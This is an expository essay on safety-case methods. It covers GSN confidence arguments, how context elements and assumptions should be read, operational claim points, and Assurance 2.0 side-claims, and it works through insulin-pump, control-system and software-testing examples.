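At the next level, the argument addresses low blood sugar by considering each way the pump delivers insulin. A context element lists three: the continuous background dose, the dose for a meal or correction, and the priming of the pump. Although worded as a definition, this list assumes as fact that there is no fourth way, and the author must defend that assumption at the claim point. The argument then divides the risk from meal and correction doses into infusions that the patient commanded and infusions that the patient did not. These two groups logically cover every case. But Hawkins and colleagues note that some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and that the definition may not make clear which group includes an infusion caused by an attacker, so two teams could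 each leave that case to the other.

### What happens to a declared assumption

Hawkins and colleagues treat assumptions as a form of context. A declared assumption therefore gets a claim point on its arrow and is defended in the confidence argument, but it remains unsupported in the safety argument. For assumption A1 in the control-system example, "All hazards have been identified", the defence might describe who did the hazard analysis, which method they used, and which past accidents they reviewed.

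The first version of their small example includes both a hazard list and an assumption that all hazards are completely and correctly identified. When they redraw the example with claim points, they keep only the list, and its claim point addresses the same concern as the assumption did. The change makes sense, because the two tests for context suit a document better than a sentence. An assumption is simply true or false, unlike a hazard list, which can be well or badly made, so a confidence argument for an assumption is hard to distinguish from an ordinary argument that it is true. An author who has such an argument could turn the assumption into a goal and put the support directly beneath it.

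The working group that maintains GSN offers another test in SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021). Any assertion made without evidence should be self-evidently true to practitioners in the field. An author following the guidance could assume that a machine will operate under normal gravity, but for almost any new machine would have to argue that all hazards have been identified.

The bigger problem with the method is the amount of work it creates. For each context element, the full template calls for three claims about trustworthiness and three about appropriateness: that there are grounds for belief, that the author has identified the deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. The pump's four context elements need 24 such claims and the strategy needs another three, so defending the top of a diagram with five hazards takes 27 claims before anyone has listed any deficits.

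Hawkins and colleagues accept that it may be impractical to write a confidence argument for every assertion in a large system's safety argument. They advise authors to choose the assertions connected with the most significant reductions in risk, and to take care over what they omit. But authors rank those reductions from the safety argument, which leaves out any hazard that nobody identified. The hazard list should therefore get a confidence argument regardless of the ranking.

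### Deficits that nobody identifies

The template includes the claim that the author has identified the assurance deficits at that point. This claim has the same form and weakness as "All hazards have been identified". An author could write a further confidence argument for it, but that argument would have deficits too. Hawkins and colleagues ask authors to identify deficits "as completely as practicable". The claim points prompt the author to look in every part of the argument, but there is no procedure for finding the gaps at any given point.

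The prompt can still help with premises that nobody wrote down, because the claim point between a goal and its strategy is the natural place to ask what else must be true for the step to work. In the control-system example, an author who took the question seriously might realise that H2 and H3 could occur together. For the pump, however, Hawkins and colleagues call this part of the confidence argument "simple to construct", because arguing over hazards is a widely accepted strategy. Wide acceptance is a reason to use the strategy, but it does not show that five hazards that are tolerable separately are still tolerable when they all affect one patient on the same day. An experienced engineer is also likely to approve a customary step without examining it.

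Unidentified deficits can also come to light when tests of the finished product reveal a fault that nobody suspected from its documentation, or when an outside reviewer asks a question that the project's engineers did not. Some ways of reducing known deficits also protect against unknown ones. For example, an interlock that cuts power to the motor whenever the guard is open will stop the restart in H4, even though nobody thought of the relay. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several lines of argument share a deficit. If the claims about H1, H2 and H3 all depend on the same analyst's understanding of the machine, the three branches give less assurance than they appear to.

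### Rushby's objection

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International who later helped develop Assurance 2.0, accepts part of the proposal in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). He agrees that confidence claims should be kept separate from the ordinary goals. He accepts claim points for evidence, because items of evidence for the same claim accumulate, and a claim that the testers followed their procedure can add to the combined support. He rejects claim points for inferences and context.

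He argues that GSN already has an element for supporting inferences, the justification. He considers it a mistake to confuse a justification, which supplies the warrant for a step, with a claim, which is a statement that can be true or false.

The distinction is logically sound but matters less in a safety case. The warrant for the pump's main step is roughly "if each credible hazard is dealt with, the pump is adequately safe". This statement can also be false, so it needs reasons to support it. GSN does not allow supporting elements beneath a justification, and it does not require a justification at all, as Rushby himself complains. Removing the claim point from GSN as it stands would leave the step with, at best, an unsupported justification. His position is stronger for a notation that requires a written justification for every step, which he would prefer.

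Rushby's objection to claim points on context depends on Graydon's proposal that context elements should only explain what terms mean. Rushby reasons that a definition cannot be right or wrong, so there is nothing to be confident about. For example, suppose a safety case defines "credible hazards" as the hazards in version 3 of the log. Nobody can refute that definition, and a claim that the pump's makers have dealt with all credible hazards could then be true even if the log omits a deadly one. The claim that the log is complete, however, can be false.

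If a context element makes a factual claim about the system, Rushby would rewrite it as an assumption or an additional premise. He also sees little difference between an assumption and any other subclaim, because the conclusion depends on all of them being true. For example, engineers may argue that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The argument also depends on there being no other modes of operation, which Rushby would count as another subclaim.

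So the disagreement is largely about where to state the premise that the hazard list is complete, and for a premise this important Rushby has the better answer. If the list is incomplete, the system may be unsafe, which is more serious than reduced confidence in the argument. Someone who reads only the main diagram should therefore see the premise there. With a confidence argument, that reader sees only a black square and has to follow it to another diagram.

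But Rushby's remedy works only if the author notices the factual premise inside the context element and writes it out. An author who only adopted his definition of context and deleted the claim points would have a tidier diagram, but the argument would have less support. Claim points are more useful for finding these premises because they attach to existing arrows, which a reviewer can question one at a time. Once the reviewer finds a premise that the conclusion needs, the author can move it into the safety argument.

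### Confidence arguments in the current standard

The working group kept all three kinds of claim point, which form an extension to the core notation in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The group now calls the safety argument a "risk argument". It also recommends a third, separate argument for conformance with standards and regulations, so that evidence of compliance is not mistaken for evidence about risk.

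SCSC uses black squares to show the two tests for context in the diagram. A square on the arrow refers to whether the context is appropriate, and a square on the context element refers to whether the document is trustworthy. In the standard's version of the insulin pump argument, each of the four context elements has both squares, so the top of the argument has nine claim points, compared with five in the 2011 version.

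Every claim point must have a corresponding confidence argument, but a paragraph of accompanying text can be enough. The group doesn't specify which arrows need a claim point, so an author can cite a hazard list without one and still comply with the notation. The extension therefore gives authors a place to defend the list but doesn't require them to do so.

The treatment of assumptions is unsettled. The group still defines an assumption as intentionally unsubstantiated, yet its rules permit a claim point on any arrow, including one that leads to an assumption. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides, also allows a claim point on the assumption itself, while the published standard mentions only elements that refer to an artefact, such as a document. The group admits that it has not clearly addressed how the new extensions interact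 with each other or with older guidance, and intends to do so in the next version. Until then, authors and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether an assumption may stay unsupported once someone has asked for confidence in it.

### Keeping the premises true in operation

A confidence argument written before a system enters service cannot show that people will keep using it as the designers expected. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) therefore adds operational claim points. They are marked with the same black square, but lead to an argument about what operators will do throughout the system's life. The designers identify the points, and some of the evidence is available only once the system is in use. Fenn and colleagues want these points to replace loose references to "standard operating procedures", which authors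 might otherwise record as an assumption or context.

In the insulin pump example, the operational argument has to show that actual use stays close enough to the definition of routine use. In hospitals, the evidence is a written procedure and audits of whether staff follow it. Outside hospitals, it is training and regular check-ups, every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every twelve months for established ones. This is much better than assuming routine use, although an established patient could depart from routine use for most of a year before anyone found out.

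Their other example is the emergency chute on an airliner, which deploys when someone opens a door unless the crew have switched the door to manual. Two parts of the design argument depend on people:

- Engineers must maintain the chute system to its design standard. The operational argument refers to the servicing schedule, a requirement for independent approval of any work, and a review of the maintenance logs before each flight.
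- The cabin crew must set the doors to manual before a normal opening. The argument refers to training, rehearsal, and a check by a second person on every flight.

These arguments resemble Leveson's table of assumptions and warning signs, since both make someone responsible for keeping a premise true. The last column of her table set out what to do when a premise fails, but Fenn and colleagues do not specify what should happen when an audit or a check-up shows that one has. They also leave common causes of failure to future work. In the pump example, all three groups of patients outside hospital depend on training and follow-up, so a clinic that cancels its appointments would weaken every branch at once. The examples are only illustrations, and the approach has yet to be evaluated with designers and operators.

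Fenn and colleagues mark the pump's hazard list for both a confidence argument and an operational argument. The confidence argument has to show that the designers' list was sufficiently complete, and the operational argument has to show that people will identify new hazards that arise in use. The operational argument would also give people a chance to identify a missed hazard, such as H4, after a near miss. Fenn and colleagues develop the operational argument for routine use in detail, but not the one for the hazard list.

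## What a context element asserts

A confidence argument about a context element makes sense only if the element asserts something that could be wrong. To examine whether it does, Graydon's 2014 paper on context compares the two most authoritative accounts of GSN at that time, Kelly's thesis and the first edition of the community standard (2011). He finds that both allow several interpretations of the same context element.

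His example is "Control System Definition", element C2 in the control-system argument. The author could mean three different things by attaching it.

| Reading | What the author means | What a reviewer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system in operation matches this definition | Whether it does |
| Label | This is the system the argument is about | Nothing, since a label is neither true nor false |
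| Pointer | Details of the system are in this document | Unclear, since a reader could look up anything in it |

If the installed system differs from the document, a context element meant as a claim is false, and the conclusion loses its support. If the element was meant only as a label, it contains no error, but the argument is then about the system in the document and may not cover the installed one.

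After a discussion with Kelly, Graydon adds a fourth possibility, that lower goals inherit only the reader's understanding of the term "control system" and not the document itself. A lower goal could then use the term but could not rely on a maximum motor speed that the definition happens to give.

No single reading fits all the published examples. In one of Kelly's, a context element explains that "sufficient" means meeting a target failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which is clearly a label for a word. "Operating Role and Context", the other element attached to the control-system goal, looks more like a pointer because the goal never mentions a role. In a third example, Kelly attaches a list of component failure modes to a fault tree, which fits none of the three readings well because the list records where the evidence came from.

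### The contradiction

The GSN standard warns against using context for information meant to support the validity of a claim. Graydon takes this to rule out reading a context element as a claim, since the conclusion depends on the claim that the system matches its definition.

Confidence arguments require the claim reading. In the original insulin-pump argument, no goal or justification states that the list of credible hazards is complete and correct, yet the step from five managed hazards to a safe pump depends on it. Authors of similar arguments without separate confidence arguments do include such a statement. Graydon concludes that attaching the list must be what asserts it. In his analysis, an author who attaches a context element under this scheme makes two claims:

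- Acceptable instantiation: the document is what its name implies. "List of credible hazards" has to be the list for this pump.
- Fitness for role: the document has every property that the argument beneath it needs. The list has to be complete and correct.

Both claims then act as unstated premises wherever the element applies. A label or a pointer cannot introduce a premise, so Graydon considers the two accounts of context mutually exclusive. He is partly criticising his own work, because he co-wrote the 2011 proposal for confidence arguments.

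The contradiction is weaker if the standard's warning covers only evidence, such as the fault tree in its example, because a hazard list is not evidence in that sense. Even then, the diagram has no separate place for the premise that the list is complete, and readers still have to guess whether anyone has asserted it.

### How two reviewers can both miss the hazard list

Graydon illustrates the danger with a large argument that several people review in parts. Reviewer A reviews the part where the author attaches the hazard list as context, and reads the context element as an explanation of the term "hazard list". Reviewer B reviews a part further down and reads the same element as a claim that the list is the right one and fit for its role. Because A sees nothing to check and B assumes that someone has already checked the list, the system could enter service with a significant hazard that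 nobody has addressed.

Both reviewers behaved reasonably, and the failure arose because they read the element differently. If both had read it as a claim, A would have checked the list. If both had read it as an explanation, B would have had a reason to ask why a list that nobody claimed was complete was enough for the argument. If A had read it as a claim and B as an explanation, the mismatch would only have wasted some effort, because A would have checked the list and B might have asked for a premise that A had already dealt with.

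In a second scenario, one reviewer thinks the operating context only limits the situations the argument covers. Another person reads a statement in the referenced document about how operators will use the system and relies on it, believing the review confirmed it. That person may be a customer or an operator, so the misunderstanding can affect people outside the review.

Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Graydon cites no accident or project in which this happened. They still show that adding reviewers does not reliably fix the problem, because each reviewer may assume that someone else is responsible for the check.

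### Context as explanation

Graydon proposes that authors use a context element only to explain a term in the argument. He calls such an explanation an explication, and sets out seven rules:

- Form: the text must read "X: Y", where X is a phrase from the argument and Y explains it, with a reference to a document where appropriate. "Hazard log" alone would not be enough, because a reader could not tell which term it explains.
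- Effect: readers should judge the argument as if Y replaced X.
- Scope: the explanation applies to the element where the author attaches it, to everything that supports that element in the same module (a separately packaged part of the argument), and to the assumptions, justifications and other contextual elements attached to any of these.
- Uniqueness: two explanations of one term may not apply to the same element.
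- Non-circularity: authors may not explain a term by means of itself, directly or through other terms.
- Presentation: explained terms should look different from the surrounding text, for example in italics or as hyperlinks.
- Loaded language: authors should not give a term a meaning so unlike its ordinary one that readers may misunderstand the argument.

The rule on effect matters most because it gives a reviewer a mechanical test for any context element. The reviewer writes out the claim in full, with the context element included, and checks what it means. For example, if "credible hazards" means the hazards in the log, the claim that the log contains all credible hazards means only that the log contains whatever it lists, which is true of any log, including an empty one.

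An author could therefore hide a weak premise in a definition only if nobody did the replacement. The loaded-language rule already forbids such definitions, but it depends on someone's judgement of what readers will misunderstand.

Graydon also wants reviewers to look for terms with more than one meaning, in everyday use or in the technical field, and to ask for an explanation that excludes the unintended meanings. An explanation can still be vague even if it has the right form.

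### The insulin pump reworked

Graydon applies the rules to the insulin-pump argument. Each of the old context elements either becomes an explanation of a named term or disappears.

| Original context element | Reworked version |
|---|---|
| Pump design documentation | "Insulin pump" means the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers |
| Definition of adequately safe and routine use | Two separate explanations: one cites a standard for "adequately safe", and the other ties "routine use" to the user's guide and treatment guidelines |
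| Details of patient types and environments | No separate element |
| List of credible hazards | "Identified credible hazards" means those in the hazard log, and a new goal states that the log is complete |

The new goal, G8, is "Hazard log contains all credible hazards". It sits beside the five goals about individual hazards, G3 to G7. Graydon also inserts an intermediate goal, G2, that all credible hazards are adequately managed. The argument for G2 now runs as follows:

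1. Every credible hazard is in the log (G8).
2. Every hazard in the log is adequately managed (G3 to G7).
3. Therefore every credible hazard is adequately managed (G2).

If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The uncertain inference, that the pump is safe because each credible hazard is managed, is now a separate step from G2 to the top goal. Someone who worries that two tolerable hazards could combine can dispute that step, and someone who worries about a missing hazard can dispute G8.

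The second premise depends on G3 to G7 covering every entry in the log. Graydon sees no need for a confidence argument about this, because a review will obviously check it. That is probably true when the author first draws the diagram, but less obvious a year later, if someone has added a sixth hazard to the log without adding a goal for it.

He would also accept G8's content as a justification, or as a reference to a goal argued in another module. Either would separate the claim about the log from the claims about hazards. He prefers an ordinary goal because the alternatives would apply across a whole area of the argument, making it harder to change and review. This objection is weaker for justifications under the current standard, which limits a justification to the element it is attached to.

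With the new definitions written out in full, the top goal is now roughly that the device in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers, meets a published definition of safety when people follow the user's guide to treat the listed conditions. This excludes any pump that a patient has altered. It therefore removes the doubt about tampering, which had to be addressed in the 2011 confidence argument, even though no one has shown that tampering is rare or harmless.

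This may be a legitimate limit on what a manufacturer promises. But a regulator who cares about the pumps patients actually wear would need a further argument, and is more likely to ask for one after reading the full version of the claim.

The explanation of "insulin pump" also presupposes that the factory ships what the design document describes, because it defines the phrase as the device in that document *as shipped*. The claim reading therefore applies again, even though the definition was supposed to make no claims. A careful reviewer could spot the assumption and ask for another goal, but an author can satisfy the "X: Y" form without noticing it.

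### What authors would give up

Graydon reviews how authors have used context elements and considers which uses his proposal would keep. It would clearly keep explanations of terms. It would keep links to documents only where they explain a term or cite evidence, because a link with no stated purpose confuses readers. He would replace Kelly's list of failure modes with a claim point on the fault tree, leading to an argument about where the tree's data came from.

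The main drawback of the new rules is that they make arguments longer. A project may use one hazard log as a list of hazards, a source of information about their severity and an indication of progress. At present, an author can attach the log once and leave readers to work out which use applies. Under the new rules, the author may have to attach several explanations, or reword goals to include the terms being explained. Graydon considers the extra length acceptable for the sake of clarity.

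Authors would also lose the shortcut of attaching a document high in the diagram and treating its adequacy as a premise everywhere below. They could still assert a premise over a large part of the argument by other means, but Graydon suspects they do this too often. He notes that in the pump argument, the premise that the log is complete may be needed at only one step.

He is less willing to accept background information and records of the circumstances in which someone wrote the argument. Many of those circumstances are irrelevant (his example is the colour of the author's clothing), and readers may interpret the rest differently. If a circumstance affects what a claim means, the author should state that meaning. The control-system author would have to either name the operating role in the top goal before explaining it or leave it out.

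Graydon looked for other uses of context in published examples and found none, but he admits that very few exist. Companies seldom publish their safety cases, so an engineer with access to unpublished ones might know of a use he missed. His proposal also applies only to GSN arguments, because other notations and plain text have no context element to redefine.

### Arguments without context nodes

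Rushby, writing a year later, says the meaning of context nodes is poorly defined and still debated. His worry resembles the story of reviewers A and B. When several people write a large argument, whoever defines a subclaim and whoever uses it must agree on what it means and where it applies. He wants authors to state the assumptions that make up this context where they define the subclaim, and he wants those assumptions checked wherever others use it. He notes that no software tool performed this check at the time.

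Combined with Graydon's rule, this leaves little use for context nodes. Definitions could go into a glossary or behind hyperlinks, and factual premises could become goals or assumptions. An author could then drop the context nodes from the diagram without removing a claim or a step of reasoning. This is consistent with Rushby's view that a precise and unambiguous meaning matters more than graphical presentation.

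A hyperlink is easier to overlook than a box on the page, particularly in print, so readers may miss that "routine use" has a special meaning. Graydon keeps the boxes and also marks the terms visually.

### What the later standards adopted

The community standard has had two new editions since Graydon's paper, and neither contains his rule. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group kept the loose definition of a context element in Version 2 (2018). That edition is weak evidence that the group rejected his rule, because work on the standard had stalled in 2014 and the group mainly released corrections that its members had already agreed on.

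Version 3 (2021) was a better opportunity to redefine context, since the group made substantial changes. SCSC's list of these changes includes the new notation for confidence arguments about context but no new definition. Adelard, which sells GSN software, lists Version 3 as the latest edition on its web page *Goal structuring notation*.

The contradiction is therefore now within one document. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group still tells authors not to support a claim with context, but it also writes that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure" and lets authors mark context elements for a confidence argument.

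Some of the group's guidance is close to Graydon's. It tells authors to check their goals for undefined terms and to write any context statement that explains a term as a full sentence. In one example, a goal concerns work done by "the contractors", and a context element states that the contractors for the project are BTR Construction. If another firm did part of the work, this sentence is either false or a definition that excludes that firm's work from the goal. Graydon's form, "the contractors: BTR Construction", would at least show that the author meant a definition.

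The group also warns about words that change meaning lower in a diagram. An author might make a claim about "software" near the top, then use context lower down to redefine the word as application software. Every lower goal could then be true even though the argument never addressed the operating system. Graydon's uniqueness rule would prohibit the second definition, whereas the group only advises care.

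A separate document moves further from his position. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* explains how to translate GSN diagrams into the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, a common format for exchanging assurance cases between tools. It divides context into two functions:

- Explanatory context becomes a claim with the status "axiomatic", the same status that a justification receives.
- Referential context, which points to a document, becomes a reference to an artefact, the same type of element as an item of evidence.

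Graydon holds that an explanation cannot be true or false, but this translation turns it into an axiomatic claim, one that authors treat as true without argument. The details also seem unsettled, because the translation script in the same document creates the claim without marking it as axiomatic. Developers could therefore give the same context element a different status depending on whether they followed the script or the text.

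### Visible premises still need support

If authors adopted Graydon's rule, the clearest gain would be that the completeness of the hazard log became a goal, so a reviewer could see at once if nobody had argued for it. The list would no longer need a confidence argument, because that argument's content would move into the support for G8.

The rule still lets an author write the same sentence as an assumption, in an oval marked A. Graydon leaves assumptions in the notation and asks only that the confidence argument cover them, along with justifications and goals used as context. An author could follow the new definition of context and still leave the premise unsupported in the safety argument, although it would be easier to find in an assumption than in a reference to a document.

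The rule also does not specify how much support is enough. An author could support G8 with the minutes of a well-run workshop where nobody thought of allergic reactions, and the argument would comply with all seven rules.

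## Assurance 2.0: turning assumptions into side-claims

Under Graydon's rule, the completeness of a hazard log becomes a goal only if the author notices that the conclusion depends on it. Assurance 2.0 requires authors to look for such premises at every step. It is the work of Robin Bloomfield, of the software company Adelard and City, University of London, and John Rushby, who had criticised confidence arguments and context nodes a few years earlier. Their short manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) kept the tree of claims and evidence from Claims-Arguments-Evidence but raised the standard for a finished step. The subclaims, together with a side-claim, should entail the claim above them, meaning that if they are all true, it must be true as well.

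### Why a suggestive step is not enough

Hazard H4 showed that the step to the top claim of the control-system argument is inductive. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) object that "every inductive step harbors an anonymous doubt", because a step that left no doubt would be deductive. They want the argument's author to remove the doubt, or at least identify it so that someone can analyse and record it.

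Rushby had worked out the reasoning in 2015. Suppose the subclaims p₁ to pₙ make a conclusion c likely without guaranteeing it. Some further premise, a, should close the gap:

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ imply c

If nobody can imagine such a premise, the step is a fallacy. If the author knows what the premise is, leaving it out is irresponsible. If the author doesn't know, Rushby argues, nobody can estimate how large the doubt is.

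That last point goes too far, because people can estimate how often something is missing without knowing what it is. If a firm has later discovered an overlooked hazard in one of every four machines it has built, the hazard list for its next machine has perhaps a one in four chance of being incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves now want people to judge a hazard analysis partly by the method's historical record. There is still a good practical reason to name the doubt, because nobody will look up the record until someone has written down that the list might be incomplete.

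Deductive steps also make a reviewer's job clearer. The reviewer can take one step at a time and has to decide only whether its conclusion could be false while everything beneath it is true. Inductive steps have no agreed standard for how strongly the subclaims must suggest the conclusion.

GSN makes this check difficult because authors may leave out the strategy and its justification. In the control-system diagram, no strategy connects the top goal to the two goals beneath it. Rushby is willing to treat such gaps as abbreviations for some standard strategy and justification, but he objects that nobody has written the standard version down, so different readers may supply different ones. When he rewrote the control-system example as text, he could not tell whether the software was there to reduce hazards or was itself a source of them, and the two cases need different arguments.

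A missing justification can conceal a complicated condition. Rushby compares three arguments that divide a system into its parts:

- A program will not crash from errors such as division by zero, because none of its components will. This is often a sound argument.
- An aeroplane is safe because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. This is a bad argument, since safe parts can make an unsafe aeroplane.
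- A system responds within 10 milliseconds because its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. This works only if whatever connects the parts takes no more than the remaining millisecond.

All three would look the same in a GSN diagram without strategies or justifications.

### Five permitted steps

Authors using Assurance 2.0 build the whole argument from five kinds of step, called blocks. Each block usually has a side-claim, and because the kinds of step are so few, much of what a side-claim has to establish is known in advance. Applied to the control system, they might look like this:

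| Block | What the author does | Example | What the side-claim has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Acceptably safe" becomes a limit on the yearly probability of injury | The limit is the right one for this machine |
| Substitution | Moves from a claim about one thing to a claim about another | What holds for the design also holds for the installed machine | The two match in every respect that affects safety |
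| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | One subclaim for each hazard | The list is complete, and the subclaims also cover combinations of hazards |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | The probabilities of H2 and H3 give a total | The formula is correct for these events |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim | A report shows that analysts calculated a figure for H3 | The report is about the current version of the machine |

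The side-claim on the substitution step states that the installed system matches the design, so a reviewer knows what to check. This removes the ambiguity Graydon found in the context element "Control System Definition".

Evidence usually enters the argument in two steps. An evidence incorporation block supports a claim about what someone measured, for example that the tests exercised the code's decisions to a certain standard. A substitution block above it then leads to a claim about what the measurement means, for example that the code contains no unreachable parts. Authors often combine these steps, which leaves the inference from the measurement to its meaning unexamined.

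Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, set out the logic of a side-claim in two equivalent forms:

side-claim ⊃ (subclaims ⊃ parent claim)

(side-claim ∧ subclaims) ⊃ parent claim

Here ⊃ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". The side-claim is a condition for the step to work in the upper form and one more premise in the lower form. Logically, then, a side-claim is no different from any other subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby draw it separately because its purpose is to show that the other subclaims are sufficient.

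### Three threats to a test campaign

The manifesto illustrates this with software testing. A developer wants to claim that the overall test process is sound, and supports this with three subclaims:

- The oracle that judges the test results is sound.
- The test procedure is sound.
- The software the developer tested is the actual software.

These subclaims entail the conclusion only if nothing else can make the process unsound. The developer therefore adds a side-claim that these three conditions are the only threats to sound testing. Bloomfield and Rushby write that this side-claim "will need to be supported by evidence, akin to hazard analysis". Someone has to search for ways a test campaign can give misleading results, much as a safety analyst searches for ways a machine can injure people.

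Unrepresentative test cases are another threat. Suppose engineers test a nuclear reactor's shutdown system with thousands of simulated coolant leaks, but most real demands on it come from power surges. The tests would reveal little about surges even if the oracle, the procedure and the software version were all in order. If a sound procedure is meant to include choosing realistic cases, the subclaim would have to state this. A nuclear case study that Rushby reproduced in 2015 has a separate claim that the test cases are realistic and statistically representative.

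Bloomfield and Rushby admit that a full account of sound testing would probably need several more subclaims, so the side-claim in their example is probably false. This shows why it helps to state the side-claim. A reader who realizes that the test cases could be unrealistic can point to the side-claim as the statement that is wrong. If the author had stated only the three subclaims and the conclusion, the reader would have had to work out what the author was assuming.

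The example also shows how they treat evidence for a subclaim. Suppose the developers checked the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system. To judge how much this helps, Bloomfield and Rushby compare how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The measure is positive when the evidence favours the claim and zero when the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. In the example, the requirements have changed a little since the previous version. The old checks would have come out the same whether or not the oracle can judge the changed requirements, so the measure is zero. They conclude that the evidence is worth nothing until someone finds out more about the requirements and the oracle. This conclusion is severe, since the old checks may still be good evidence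 for the unchanged requirements, but the subclaim also covers the changed ones.

Assurance 2.0 proposes that specialists write a "theory" of sound testing, so that each project doesn't have to draw up its own list of threats to testing. The theory would be a separate document that experts can review and many projects can cite in their side-claims. Specialists are more likely than a busy project team to think of threats such as unrealistic test cases, but any threat they overlook would be missing from every argument that relies on their theory.

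### "Something missing here"

Early in a project, authors often can't make a step deductive because they don't yet know what it depends on. The manifesto allows for this. A software tool could add a side-claim to the step that reads "something missing here". The tool then treats the step as deductive, and the side-claim stays in the diagram, without evidence, as a reminder of the gap. In early trial calculations, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the side-claim a confidence of only 1%.

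The 2022 report gives authors three ways to record such a doubt. They can mark the step with a triangle, although the triangle has no meaning in the accompanying software. They can attach a defeater, a stated reason why the step may be wrong. Or they can add an unsupported subclaim that something is "possibly missing".

An author can make any step deductive by adding the placeholder side-claim "if these subclaims are true, so is the conclusion". Even the argument that an aeroplane is safe because its wheels are safe then becomes logically valid. This meets the deductive requirement without any knowledge of the system. The author starts to do useful work by replacing the placeholder with a specific claim, such as "the machine has no hazards other than H1, H2 and H3", and then looking for evidence.

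Only a person can tell whether a side-claim is specific enough. Bloomfield and Rushby's prototype tool checks that the parts of an argument connect properly, but it doesn't interpret the claims. It also treats every step as accepted unless someone attaches a defeater. They considered giving reviewers a box to tick for each step, but chose this default because a defeater records the reason for a disagreement. But this makes a step nobody has read look the same as one a reviewer has examined and accepted.

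### What the author has to supply

In their later work, Bloomfield and Rushby don't require evidence for every side-claim. In the 2024 paper, an author can support a side-claim with its own argument, make it the top claim of a separate case, or leave it "unsupported as an explicit assumption". Anyone who disagrees can challenge it with a defeater. Their two-page summary, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, also lists assumptions among the points where a finished argument may end.

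| Document | Steps in the finished argument | Where a branch may end |
|---|---|---|
| Manifesto (2020) | Deductive, with inductive steps only where strictly necessary | The example's side-claim needs evidence |
| Report (2022, revised 2024) | Deductive whenever possible | Evidence or, exceptionally, a calculation; a footnote also allows claims marked as assumptions |
| Paper (2024) | Subclaims and side-claim entail the conclusion | Evidence, assumptions, separate cases, or doubts that someone has knowingly accepted |
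| Summary (October 2024) | Deductive; otherwise the author flags the step as inductive and takes special care | Evidence, assumptions, residual risks, or separate completed cases |

So someone writing the control-system argument could add "all hazards have been identified" as a side-claim, mark it as an assumption and have a complete argument. This structure is no stricter than a GSN oval marked A.

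A complete argument still has to be sound. The 2024 paper's definition of soundness requires reviewers to accept the justification for every reasoning step and every item of evidence, but it doesn't mention assumptions, which are neither. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) fills this gap by listing assumptions among the things that people have to check. On this reading, an author may leave an assumption unsupported, but a reviewer who doubts it should not accept the case.

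### When to stop

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for accepting a case is indefeasibility, a term from the theory of knowledge. The argument must be convincing enough, and credible doubts addressed thoroughly enough, to give confidence that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Developers and reviewers can also use this standard to decide when to stop work.

The standard doesn't require them to remove every doubt. For example, engineers may design a system to tolerate any two faults because they have good reason to expect no more than two on any mission. A third fault is still possible. The engineers can leave this doubt in place if they have considered how likely a third fault is and how much harm it would do, and have recorded their decision to accept the risk.

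It makes sense to focus the search for doubts on those that could change the decision. In the control-system example, nobody needs to settle whether hazard H3 has a yearly probability of 0.0009 or 0.0008, because both are below the limit. Finding that the hazard list is incomplete, however, could easily change the decision.

People can't observe whether they have met the standard of indefeasibility. According to the manifesto, a case stops being indefeasible when there may be doubts nobody knows about. There may always be such doubts, so Bloomfield and Rushby limit the requirement to credible ones. But the engineers who never thought of the relay in H4 would have been confident that no credible doubt remained. Their claim would have had the same form as "all hazards have been identified" and would have been wrong for the same reason. Indefeasibility is a standard for how convinced reviewers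 should be, but they need another way to find out whether their conviction is justified. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a deliberate search for defeaters.

### In defence of declared assumptions

Supporters of GSN can reply that every argument has to stop somewhere. The ancient Greek sceptics pointed out that repeatedly asking for reasons leads to an endless chain, a circle, or an unsupported claim. The same problem arises in the testing example. A review of possible threats could support the side-claim that there are only three, but the author would then have to show that the reviewers were competent and looked in the right places. Their training records might help, but the author would also need evidence that the training was adequate.

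In Assurance 2.0, this chain can end in an assumption, in evidence that reviewers consider weighty enough, or in a justification that they accept once they understand it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore can't object to a premise merely because it is unsupported. They have to show that it is too important or too doubtful to leave unsupported.

When a claim has no good evidence, declaring it as an assumption is also more honest and accurate than citing weak evidence for it. If every claim needed evidence, some authors would attach weak evidence to claims that nobody can establish. For example, the minutes of a hazard workshop may reassure a regulator who would have questioned a bare statement that the hazard list is complete.

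Some useful assumptions are false. Engineers often calculate as if a component failed at a constant rate, although most components wear out. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, find them in the model assumptions and decompositions of safety arguments. They suggest that safety case authors use side-claims to justify each simplification and show that it is "true enough" for the decision. For example, an author who assumes a constant failure rate could claim that wear has little effect on the rate in the first five years, and that the operator replaces the component within that time. Evidence can support both claims, whereas nobody could prove that the rate is constant.

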